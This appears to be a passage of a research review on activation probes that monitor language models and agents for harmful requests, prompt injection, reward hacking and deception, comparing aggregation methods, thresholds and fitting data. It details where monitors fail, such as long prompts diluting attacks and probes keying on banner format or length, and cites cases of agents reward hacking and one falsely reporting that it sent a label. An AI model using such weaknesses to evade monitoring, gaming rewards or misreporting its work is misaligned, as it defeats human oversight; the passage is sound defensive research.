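Suppose each harmful token's attention score is 5 higher than any other token's, which gives it about 148 times the weight. In the short prompt, the harmful tokens receive 98 percent of the total weight. In the long one, which has 899,900 other tokens, their share falls to 1.6 percent. Training on short prompts does little to teach the probe the much larger gap in weight that long prompts require.

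Taking the highest score avoids dilution:

| Method | Score at 400 tokens | Score at 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3.90 | −0.92 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 |

But the maximum has the opposite problem, because false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 400 tokens causes a false alarm 0.04 percent of the time. At 900,000 tokens, the rate is 59 percent. Choosing the threshold on short prompts would not reveal this increase.

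Both problems appeared in the Gemini tests. The ordinary attention probe missed 87.9 percent of long attacks but raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. When the researchers trained the probe with attention but took the maximum at test time, it missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44 percent of the long harmless prompts.

### Aggregating over windows

Kramár and colleagues developed two main alternatives. Both first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$ for token $j$. MultiMax then uses several scoring directions $v_h$, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each one finds anywhere in the prompt:

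$$s_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h}\max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j)$$

The other design, which they selected for further experiments, looks for a suspicious stretch of text instead of a single token. It computes an attention-weighted average over every window of $w=10$ neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. For a single head, this is

$$s_{\text{window}} = \max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

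where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$. The length of the prompt no longer affects the average, because only ten tokens compete for weight. Isolated spikes also matter less. With equal weights, one token that scores 8 among nine that score −1 gives a window average of −0.1, just below the threshold, while a harmful stretch keeps its score of 4. The protection is only partial, since an isolated token with a high attention weight can still dominate its window.

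Isolated words also cause false alarms in shorter conversations. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied false alarms on harmless discussions of biology and chemistry. Earlier probes raised them even though their training data included many harmless texts on the same subjects. The researchers blame methods in which a few high-scoring tokens can determine the result. Their probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, and its training penalises uneven evidence in harmless conversations. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, this raised the detection rate by about 36 percent relative to strong earlier probes.

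But the windows overlap, so one extreme token raises 16 of them and could fill all eight places by itself. The penalty during training may therefore account for much of the gain. On the high-stakes datasets of McKenzie and colleagues, where conversations are about a tenth as long, the gain over the closest earlier method was about one point or less.

### What architecture and training data fixed

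The next table gives error rates for four of the Gemini probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests. "Long training" means the attention probe's fitting data also included long prompts. Errors are false alarms on harmless prompts and misses on attacks.

| Test data | Linear, mean | Attention | Attention, long training | Rolling windows | Prompted Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
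| Harmless: ordinary, short | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: security, short | 11.4% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless: long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: multi-turn | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attacks: short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks: long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks: multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
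| Attacks: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks: automated red teaming | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted test error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.38% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

Either remedy was enough on long prompts. The rolling-window probe missed only 3 percent of long attacks, even though it was trained without long prompts. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate from 88 to 1 percent, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. Both sets of long prompts consist of a request surrounded by code, so these results may not apply to long conversations.

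The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, an automated system for improving programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The best one missed 4.8 percent of long attacks. They fitted it only to short prompts, but feedback on some long prompts guided the search for its design.

Better aggregation also seems to explain most of the improvement on known jailbreaks, which were absent from the training data. The linear probe missed 70 percent of them when it averaged over the whole prompt. A linear probe trained in the same way, but using the maximum of a moving average over the tokens, missed 3 percent. This second probe had about the same false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts, but it flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations.

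Neither a better architecture nor training on long prompts solved the multi-turn problem. The better architecture cut misses from 63 to 26 percent, while training on long prompts lowered them only modestly for the attention probe. Prompted Flash missed half as many as the rolling-window probe but raised more false alarms. The differences in false alarms are uncertain because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 harmless conversations. In a set that size, the attention probe's 3.3 percent would be two false alarms, and the rolling-window probe's 11.5 percent would be seven.

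Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Their results support the claim about architecture more directly. Every probe in the main comparison was trained on the same 41 multi-turn attacks, about 1.3 percent of the training set. Without a version trained on none, or on many more, it is impossible to tell how much these examples helped. Long-context training is the only data change the researchers tested separately.

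On 12 public datasets with no shift between training and test data, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the new designs. Architectures that score similarly on familiar data can therefore differ widely on deployment traffic. Seed mattered much less than architecture. Picking the best of 100 seeds on the validation data typically lowered the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points, whereas the best architecture's error was 3.9 points lower than the linear probe's.

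The weighted error can be low even when a probe has a serious failure, because it gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The attention probe scored 3.53 percent despite missing nearly nine in ten long attacks. No method was close to reliable overall on the adversarial sets, and the selected probe missed 42 percent of the red-teaming prompts.

### Pairing a probe with a prompted classifier

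A language model that reads each request can be more accurate than a probe, but running one on all traffic is expensive. A cascade uses it only when the probe is unsure. With a probe score $s$ and two thresholds, the decision is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases}\text{harmless} & s\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

In the Gemini tests, the selected probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Combining it with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The confidence intervals overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. At every level of spending, the probe worked better with Flash than with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro.

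Kramár and colleagues report that the lowest-error setting passes 8 percent of requests to Flash, although an appendix gives the share as about 3 percent. If all requests cost the same, passing on 8 percent would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash for everything. The figure of a fiftieth may therefore refer to a different setting, or the requests passed on may be shorter than average.

McKenzie and colleagues found similar savings on high-stakes interactions. They sent the cases closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, checking 40 percent of cases this way was as accurate as using the language model on all of them.

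*Exstill* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's system, a linear probe screens all traffic to Claude and passes whatever it flags to a stronger combination of a probe and a classifier. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1 percent to computing costs. The system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that Anthropic's probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks when both were set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations.

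In either kind of cascade, if the probe gives a long attack the same low score as harmless code, the request never reaches the language model, which therefore cannot correct the mistake. The probe's fitting data still limits what the system can catch, and the thresholds need testing on the kinds of input where the probe is weakest.

Kramár and colleagues say that these findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. They do not say which probe design or thresholds the live system uses, or whether it includes a cascade. Their published error rates come from test sets, not from live traffic, and cover only what users send to the model.

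## Activation monitors on the step-by-step records of AI agents

A monitor for an AI agent has to cover more than users' messages, because an agent works by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The agent reads whatever those tools return, and it can do harm through its actions as well as its words.

### What agent records contain

A step is one pass through the agent's loop: the model reasons, calls a tool and receives the result. A run, which some papers call an episode or a trajectory, is the whole sequence of steps on one task. If $c_0$ is the system prompt and the task, $a_t$ is the model's output at step $t$ and $o_t$ is the tool's response, the context grows as

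$$c_t = (c_{t-1},\, a_t,\, o_t)$$

An agent's activations at any step depend on everything before that step. Much of that context is code, file listings, web pages and error messages, and it can get long enough to cause the dilution that made simple probes fail on Gemini's longest prompts.

The format is also very repetitive. In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) required their agents to write exactly one "Think" field and one "Act" field at every step. Neighbouring steps of a run share most of their text, so a random split of steps would put nearly the same material in the training and test sets. Chat templates, which turn a conversation into the model's input, also affect what the context contains. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, the templates of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 delete the agent's earlier reasoning from the context, while Kimi K3's keeps it.

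A probe may also pick up how hard a task is or how long the run has lasted. To check for this, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) keeps all runs of a task on the same side of each split and compares its probes with a baseline that uses only the token position and the number of turns.

Labels are harder to assign than in chat, because harm can build up over several steps. Luo and colleagues give the example of an agent that creates an empty script and changes its permissions, which is harmless until a later step writes an attack into the file. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to forward a return label but could not read the attachment. It wrote its own text file under the original name, emailed it and told the user it had sent the label. Only the earlier tool output shows that the report was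 false.

In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) labeled two turns in each of 1,139 runs: the first visible sign of risk, and the point where continuing would cause irreversible harm. They asked 16 language models to read the runs as text and interrupt them. The best model both interrupted between those two turns and named the right type of risk in 41 percent of runs.

### A reward-hack detector applied to agents

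Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for the goal while failing the intended task. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) applied a detector fitted on ordinary text generation to agents. They had fine-tuned several versions of each model: Control on harmless data, Hack on examples of reward hacking, and Mix05, Mix10 and Mix50 on increasing shares of those examples. The detector combines an SAE with a linear classifier that separates Control activations from Hack activations. Its labels record which version produced each activation, regardless of whether the text at that point showed reward hacking.

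The main test was Gameable ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks with added actions such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task is complete. The table shows the results for Qwen.

| Version | Steps | Mean detector score | Steps that chose the easy grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,786 | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| Mix05 | 609 | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| Mix10 | 609 | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| Mix50 | 609 | 0.894 | 22.5% |
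| Hack | 2,709 | 0.966 | 1.0% |

The score is between 0 and 1, but it is not the probability of an exploit. If it were, we would expect exploits on half of Control's steps and nearly all of Hack's. Mix10 also has the lowest score, yet it cheats far more often than Control. The baseline depends on the model too, since Llama's Control version averages 0.005. A detector that has learned to tell two versions of a model apart may give a high score throughout a run, even though an exploit happens at a particular step, when the model has an opportunity and decides to take it.

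Wilhelm and Kao therefore fitted a second model, this time on agent steps, to estimate the risk of the next action:

$$\Pr(y_{t+1}=1)=\sigma\big(w\cdot[z_t,c_t]+b\big), \qquad H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $z_t$ summarises the detector score and the token entropy $H$ over the reasoning in step $t$. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. The variable $c_t$ holds a few facts about the situation, such as the step number, the previous action and whether an exploit is available.

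They predicted whether the next step would be any bad action, including invalid moves (53 percent of next steps), and whether it would be an explicit exploit (2.5 percent). Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all detection rates. A random ranking scores the same as the base rate, so the table gives the gain over the base rate.

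| Next action | Inputs | AUROC | Gain over base rate | Caught by flagging 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Detector score | 0.565 | 0.020 | 19.7% |
| Bad | Entropy | 0.601 | 0.102 | 25.7% |
| Bad | Score, entropy and context | 0.667 | 0.164 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Detector score | 0.769 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Score and entropy | 0.744 | 0.131 | 61.4% |
| Exploit | Score, entropy and context | 0.756 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

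When used alone to flag a fifth of the steps, the detector score was no better than flagging at random, which would catch a fifth of the bad actions. Adding entropy and context helped, although the AUROC of 0.667 is still modest. The benefit is doubtful for exploits, where entropy raised the gain from 0.109 to 0.131 but lowered both the AUROC and the share caught.

These figures pool all five versions. Judging by the rates in the first table, about three quarters of the 184 exploits came from Mix50, which supplied a twelfth of the steps, so a score that only recognised Mix50 would appear to predict exploits well. Within Mix50, the detector score had an AUROC of 0.834 in the best configuration, with 39 exploits, so it probably also carries some information about individual steps.

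The other setting, WebShop, simulates online shopping, where the risk is a bad purchase. Wilhelm and Kao tested only the combination of detector score and entropy there, so the results do not show what either contributes or whether adding context would help. AUROC for predicting a bad purchase at the next step was 0.596 on Qwen, with only 30 such purchases, and 0.649 on Llama, with only 12. The ALFWorld test runs came from the same environment as the runs used to fit the predictor, and the WebShop results do not show whether a predictor fitted in ALFWorld would work in WebShop.

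### From a good score to a usable alarm

A probe fitted on the right kind of data still needs a threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied how to choose one in four settings, fitting monitors separately in each. Two settings involve single prompts. One uses the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues, and in the other the monitor predicts whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request. The remaining two use agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. In AgentDojo, tool results contain injected instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates a customer-management web application, and the monitor predicts failure.

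Gao set each threshold on separate harmless cases, aiming for 95 percent confidence that at most 5 or 10 percent of new harmless cases would raise an alarm. This takes a minimum number of cases. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among $m$ harmless cases. It lets through more than a share $\alpha$ of false alarms only if all $m$ scores happen to fall below the true cut-off, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. So

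$$(1-\alpha)^m\le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

A 5 percent limit requires 59 cases, and a 10 percent limit requires 29. The cases have to be independent, so fifty steps from one run do not count as fifty cases. The table shows the monitors that combine activations with features of the text.

| Setting | Harmless cases for threshold | AUROC | Detected at 5% limit | Detected at 10% limit | Actual false alarms at 10% limit |
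|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

ST-WebAgentBench had too few harmless cases to set a threshold at either limit. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, so its false positive rate of zero is uninformative. On the high-stakes prompts, the small sample forced the threshold up, which kept false alarms well under the limit but reduced detections.

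AgentDojo had enough cases, but harmless cases scored higher on the test tasks than on the tasks used to set the threshold. With activations alone, a threshold set to limit false alarms to 10 percent produced 14 false alarms in 75 cases. If the two sets of tasks had been alike, that many would occur by chance about once in 600 trials. The tasks were new, but the benchmark, agent and type of attack stayed the same, so a threshold can fail even when the environment doesn't change.

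Another AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5 percent limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the injection. Adding the activations to a text-only monitor did not help either. At the 10 percent limit, the monitor caught exactly the same cases with or without them.

The AgentDojo results depend on what counts as a case. Gao treated ten attempts at a task as one case, which gave a harmless task up to ten chances to cause a false alarm. With a single attempt per task and a new threshold, the combined monitor detected 14 percent of unsafe attempts at the 5 percent limit. At the 10 percent limit, detection ranged from 0 to 96 percent depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used. All the detections at the 5 percent limit came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the text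 monitor's false positive rate was 14 percent, compared with 3 percent overall.

The study has only 38 positive cases and uses one layer of one small model, so it cannot show how often agent monitors fail. But it gives clear examples of monitors that rank cases well without producing usable alarms.

### Probes fitted on command-line runs

Luo and colleagues fitted their probes directly on agent steps. They used three open models as agents and ran them on 98 malicious and 96 harmless command-line tasks. They labelled a step harmful if it directly carried out part of an attack, and harmless if it was a refusal or belonged to a harmless task. Each probe reads the last token of the context, just before the agent writes its next action. The training and test sets share no tasks.

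| Model | Test steps | Harmful steps | Probe accuracy | Best text-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 469 | 241 | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 236 | 78 | 97.5% | 94.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86 | 14 | 95.3% | 89.5% |

The results are strong on held-out tasks of the same kind, though slightly inflated because the researchers appear to have chosen the layer by its test accuracy. On Gemma, a monitor that called every step harmless would be 84 percent accurate. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply 5 false alarms in 158 harmless steps on Qwen and 3 in 72 on Gemma. This rate of 3 to 4 percent is high for a monitor that checks every step.

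The probe may be detecting malicious tasks rather than harmful steps. The user's request stays in the context throughout, and the evaluation seems to leave out most of the preparatory steps in malicious tasks. A probe that only recognised malicious requests would therefore get most labels right, except on refusals.

The team's test of early warning fits this explanation. The probes flagged 12 of 13 steps that came just before a harmful one on Llama, and 30 of 31 on Qwen. Luo and colleagues see this as preliminary evidence that the activations predict harm. But these steps were not yet harmful by the team's definition, and a probe that responded to the request would also flag them. The test included only steps that came just before a harmful one, so it cannot measure how often the probes raise false alarms.

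The researchers also tested the Qwen probe on a new kind of data, in which the harm did not come from the user's request. In these runs, the user's task was harmless and a malicious instruction arrived in the tool output. The probe did not reliably flag the steps where this happened, even though the agent, the format and the command line were familiar.

### Scoring the change each new piece of context causes

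Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, designed a monitor called DART for harm that builds up over a run. It compares the activation before and after each new segment of context, such as a user message or a tool result, and adds up the changes along a direction $u$:

$$r_i=(h_{i+1}-h_i)\cdot u, \qquad A_t=\sum_{i\le t} r_i=(h_{t+1}-h_0)\cdot u$$

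The direction is initially the mean change in harmful runs minus the mean change in harmless ones. Scores along this direction separate individual segments fairly well, but summing them over a run can fail. In one analysis of Qwen3-8B, ordinary segments scored about −6 on average. Five such segments would bring the total to −30, and an attack scoring +20 would raise it only to −10, still below its starting value of zero. In all 40 harmful runs in that analysis, the total peaked on the first segment.

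To correct this, the researchers removed from $u$ the average harmless change and the main directions in which harmless changes vary. In two Qwen models, the average change mostly tracked how far into the run the segment came, while the main directions separated tool results from user messages, and one tool from another. Segment length explained little. Ordinary tool use therefore leaves large, regular traces in the activations, and a direction fitted without accounting for them can easily pick them up.

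The main tests used held-out runs from the same benchmarks as the fitting data, with a separate direction for each benchmark and model. On ASEval, which inserts malicious instructions into otherwise harmless runs, the correction raised AUROC from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98 across six models. It raised the detection rate from 7–40 percent to 60–85 percent, with no false alarms in 40 harmless runs per model. However, about 15 percent of the detections came before the attack had arrived, so they were false alarms too.

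MT-AgentRisk splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable on their own. DART caught every one of these attacks. Its threshold was meant to give a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, but the actual rate ranged from 0 to 28 percent depending on the model. This is another case where a threshold did not carry over exactly to new runs.

Results on new environments are more mixed. Directions fitted on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tools had a mean AUROC of 0.925 on the fourth, compared with 0.884 for scoring the activation itself instead of the change. On R-Judge, a set of safe and unsafe agent records without injected instructions, the researchers fitted directions on four domains and tested them on the fifth. The average AUROC was 0.77 on one model and 0.80 on another. It was about 0.95 for finance and little more than 0.6 for connected devices. When the agent itself chose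 to misuse a tool, even directions refitted on such cases reached only 0.65 to 0.71 on the more capable models.

A controlled test by Wang and colleagues helps explain this pattern. They inserted different texts into the same context on Qwen3-8B. The monitor flagged every malicious instruction and no long harmless passages, but it flagged 98 percent of harmless instructions in the same wrapper. It mainly detects whether a tool result contains an instruction, so a monitor like this might flag installation guides or emails that ask for a reply.

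This also makes the good AgentDojo result compatible with Gao's poor one. In Gao's test, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would obey an injection, and detecting the injection would not help because every case contained one.

### Monitors fitted on chat and used on agents

The best evidence that a monitor fitted on chat can work on agent records comes from the FAR.AI probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues, which were fitted mostly on short conversations. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of agents with a hidden side task, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, while the strongest text monitor that did not see the agent's reasoning reached 0.977. On BashArena, which has 628 main tasks and 3,140 runs, the probes reached 0.980 and the strongest such text monitor 0.976. Both tests label the first step that pursues the side task, and every step after it, as positive.

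The question and prewritten answer that the researchers add to each agent record probably help the probe transfer. The probe reads only the tokens of that exchange, and 76 percent of the training examples end in a similar one. The long agent record still affects the activations at those tokens, but the text there resembles the training data. A probe that reads the tool calls might transfer much worse.

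However, the fitting data includes some agent runs as well as chat. BashArena was also the set that needed a more specific question, and an AUROC of 0.98 does not guarantee a usable threshold, as the AgentDojo results showed.

These results are fairly strong evidence that chat-style data can be enough for this type of probe, but they don't show whether agent records would be better. The reward-hack detector was also transferred from text generation to agents, with worse results, but it differed in its target, labels and models as well as its fitting text. No study seems to have made a direct comparison, which would fit the same probe on equal amounts of chat and agent data, then test both versions on agent runs from new environments.

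The data from Zhang and colleagues would suit a small version of this. They fitted deception probes on real agent runs and added synthetic dialogues with simulated tool feedback because examples of concealment and evasive wording were scarce. They recorded the activations of the same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, on both. Fitting one probe on the real runs and another on the synthetic dialogues, then testing both on held-out real runs, would show how well synthetic dialogues can replace real records.

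## How to choose and check fitting data for a safety monitor

Most failures in the earlier cases occurred on text unlike the monitor's fitting data. Only some of the studies tested a remedy, and none tested a complete method for building a monitor. The procedure below therefore combines measured results with judgement.

### Ten steps

1. State the threat and the traffic (partly judgement). Write down which behaviour should raise an alarm and what text the monitor will read. The performance of deception probes depended mainly on the choice of instruction pair, but how finely to divide a threat is a judgement.
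2. Collect harmless traffic from deployment (partly judgement). A deception probe with a threshold set on Alpaca kept its false alarms low only on similar text. This supports using real traffic for thresholds. Using it for fitting as well is a judgement.
3. Obtain positives, from the monitored model itself where possible. Luikham's probes fitted on spontaneous lies also caught instructed ones, and transfer in the other direction was worse.
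4. Add hard negatives that share a topic or format with the positives. The agent monitor DART flagged nearly all harmless instructions placed in tool results.
5. Vary format, language, length and number of turns (partly judgement). Adding long prompts repaired a Gemini probe that had missed most long attacks. The right proportions are unknown.
6. Hold out whole data sources instead of random rows. Near-perfect probes for malicious prompts failed on new datasets.
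7. Refit on a second corpus and with a second seed. He and colleagues could attribute the differences between English and Chinese lenses to language because they had also refitted lenses within each language.
8. Set the threshold on separate deployment data. On AgentDojo, false alarms on new tasks went well over the limit that the threshold was meant to keep.
9. Record the corpus with the tool (judgement). Cooney and colleagues could reproduce Apollo's detection rate only from the released code.
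10. Recheck when the model or the traffic changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning a model often spoils a probe fitted before the update.

### Probe, dictionary or lens

If labelled examples exist and the goal is to raise an alarm, a probe is the natural first choice because it takes little compute and may need only a few thousand examples.

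A dictionary is better suited to inspecting data. In the Anthropic and DeepMind experiments, features showed that the classes differed by accident in their formatting instructions and question marks. Dictionaries can also help when there are no harmful examples to learn from. Their value as detectors varies by model. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested probes for malicious prompts on datasets not used to fit them. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for one on SAE features. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe did better, with 76.2 percent accuracy compared with 68.3 percent for the raw probe. A developer who already has a dictionary for the model should test both kinds of probe.

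A lens needs no labels and can help a person interpret a flagged step, but the words it shows depend on the corpus it was fitted on. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) scored the readings of a Jacobian lens by counting words from a fixed list, such as "false" and "wrong", among the top ten tokens. The list has 15 English and 35 Chinese words because the lens showed both languages on Qwen3-8B, and an English list alone would have undercounted.

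### Hard negatives in the attack's own format

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* that a missing hard negative can hide a probe's weakness. They fitted a probe to detect malicious banners on web pages, using activations from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, as it replayed recorded browsing tasks. The probe separated steps with a malicious banner from ordinary steps with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then changed the banner's content but kept its position, font and colours, and tested whether the probe scored the malicious version higher.

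| Replacement banner | AUROC, malicious against replacement |
|---|---|
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish an attack from gibberish, so it had probably learned mainly to detect a banner with text on it. The test used only 20 runs, and the 95 percent interval for gibberish is 0.33 to 0.65, so a moderate difference is still possible.

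The team also hid attacks in page text and tool results. A classifier given only four facts about each step, including how much longer the step's prompt was than the clean version, had an AUROC of 1.000. The probe scored 0.705 and 0.771. Inserting an attack into an otherwise identical step always makes the step longer, so length alone was enough to identify the attacks.

Before fitting a probe, developers can check whether length, step number or source predicts the label. If any of them does, the harmless class needs insertions of the same length and style.

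### Holding out whole sources

Leave-one-source-out validation repeats the fit once for each source. With sources $D_1,\dots,D_K$, the result for source $k$ is

$$R_k=\text{performance of } f_{-k} \text{ on } D_k$$

where $f_{-k}$ is a probe fitted on every source except $D_k$. Once the test is complete, the developer fits the final probe on all of them.

*When Benchmarks Lie* tested probes on held-out datasets, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which holds out random prompts, but 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Official test splits also overestimated performance, with an AUROC of 0.997, because they came from the same sources as the training data. On emails from the company Enron, for example, accuracy was 99.2 percent on the official split and 82.6 percent when the probe was trained without any of them.

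Results for one model may not apply to another. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset held out from fitting, while a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

Deciding what counts as a source is the hardest step. Two datasets built with the same method can share the same shortcuts, so holding out one of them overstates the monitor's performance. *When Benchmarks Lie* merged two datasets into one source because they used identical system prompts. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, likewise merged heart recordings from the same location. They found that random splits overestimated accuracy at new hospitals. Leaving out whole sources gave estimates that had almost no bias but varied more.

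It seems sensible to treat synthetic prompts from the same generator and template as a single source. For agents, a source could be a customer or a set of tools. Developers should report the result on the worst source as well as the average, since an average can hide a complete failure on one source. AUROC can't be computed for a source with only harmful or only harmless examples, so developers should report its error rate at the chosen threshold instead.

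This kind of validation measures the problem but does not fix it. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing directions that identify the dataset, changed the held-out results by −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points. A good result is also weak evidence that the monitor will work against attackers who adapt to it.

### Broad, matched and synthetic data

Natarajan and colleagues fitted some probes directly on 80 percent of each deception test set. On nine of the ten sets, these probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the remaining examples, far above the average for the default instruction pair. Matched data can evidently help a great deal, but the fitting and test examples came from the same sets, so these scores have the same weakness as those from any random split.

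The FAR.AI deception probes are the best evidence for using broad data, because they transferred well after being fitted on 28 families of transcripts. A reasonable compromise is to fit one broad probe on data that includes examples of every threat on the list. A matched probe is worth adding only if it catches cases the broad one misses and the two together stay within the false alarm limit. Broad data has a further drawback for dictionaries, because unrelated topics have to share a fixed number of features.

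Real positives are usually scarce, and most of them are more useful for testing than for fitting. If a monitor catches all 20 real attacks in a test, we can be 95 percent confident that its detection rate is at least 86 percent. Raising that bound to 95 percent takes 59 attacks without a miss. A small number of real positives can still improve the fit, as 32 real examples clearly did for the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues. With 100 real attacks, a developer could fit on 32 and test on the other 68.

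Synthetic examples can supply the rest of the fitting data, as long as the same generator also writes harmless examples under similar instructions. Expert time is most useful where the classes are hardest to tell apart. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled both the short attacks and the short harmless requests that resemble them.

### Privacy of user traffic

Live traffic is the most representative source of harmless data, but it is also the most sensitive. Removing personal information from it, as Kramár and colleagues did, can create a new shortcut, because a probe may treat a marker such as "[NAME]" as a sign of safety if it appears only in the harmless class. Replacing names with realistic invented ones in both classes avoids this and keeps the text closer to live traffic.

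Storing activations instead of text still leaves a privacy problem, because probes can detect personal information in activations. Setting a threshold requires storing less data, since the developer can run the monitor silently and keep only its scores. Someone still has to read a few high-scoring conversations to check whether they were harmless, so the developer needs the right to read them and a limit on how long the text is kept.

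### Moving a chat monitor to an agent product

Suppose a company has a probe that flags chat requests for help with cyberattacks, and the company is now launching a coding agent whose runs typically last 50 steps. The figures for this company are invented.

The company first has to redefine the threat. In chat, the harm lay in the user's request, but an agent can also obey an instruction on a web page or assemble an attack from steps that each look harmless. The company decides that an alarm should mean "the agent is about to carry out part of an attack", whoever asked for it. A step in which the agent reads a malicious page and ignores it therefore counts as harmless.

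It then collects harmless runs from early customers and divides them by customer into fitting, threshold and test data. For positives, it runs its own agent on attack tasks in a sealed environment. Some of the instructions come from the user, and others are hidden in tool results. The hard negatives include authorised security tests, installation guides full of commands, and runs in which the agent refuses.

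The company fits one probe on chat, one on agent runs and one on both, with equal numbers of examples and two seeds each. It tests them on browser tasks and a collection of attacks, both excluded from the fitting data. Published research lacks a comparison between chat and agent data, and this test gives the company one for its own product.

The best probe raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless steps. If the steps are independent and the true false alarm rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. It falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.1 percent, so the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate per step is no higher. Even so, at 0.1 percent per step the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is

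$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

Steps in the same run are not independent, because they share most of their context. An unusual file that triggers one false alarm may trigger another at every later step. Gao shows that for $n$ steps with a false alarm rate of $p$ each, the rate per run is between $p$ and $np$. Here the rate would be 0.1 percent if false alarms always occurred at every step of a run together, and 5 percent if no run ever had more than one. If the steps were independent, it would be close to the upper limit.

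Dependence between steps also weakens the evidence for the 0.1 percent bound. If the 3,000 steps came from 60 runs of 50 steps, the company may have only 60 independent observations. Sixty independent runs without a false alarm give an upper bound of 4.9 percent on the rate per run, however the steps within each run are related. The rate per step could be as high as 4.9 percent too, if the steps in a run raise false alarms together.

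### Setting the threshold on whole runs

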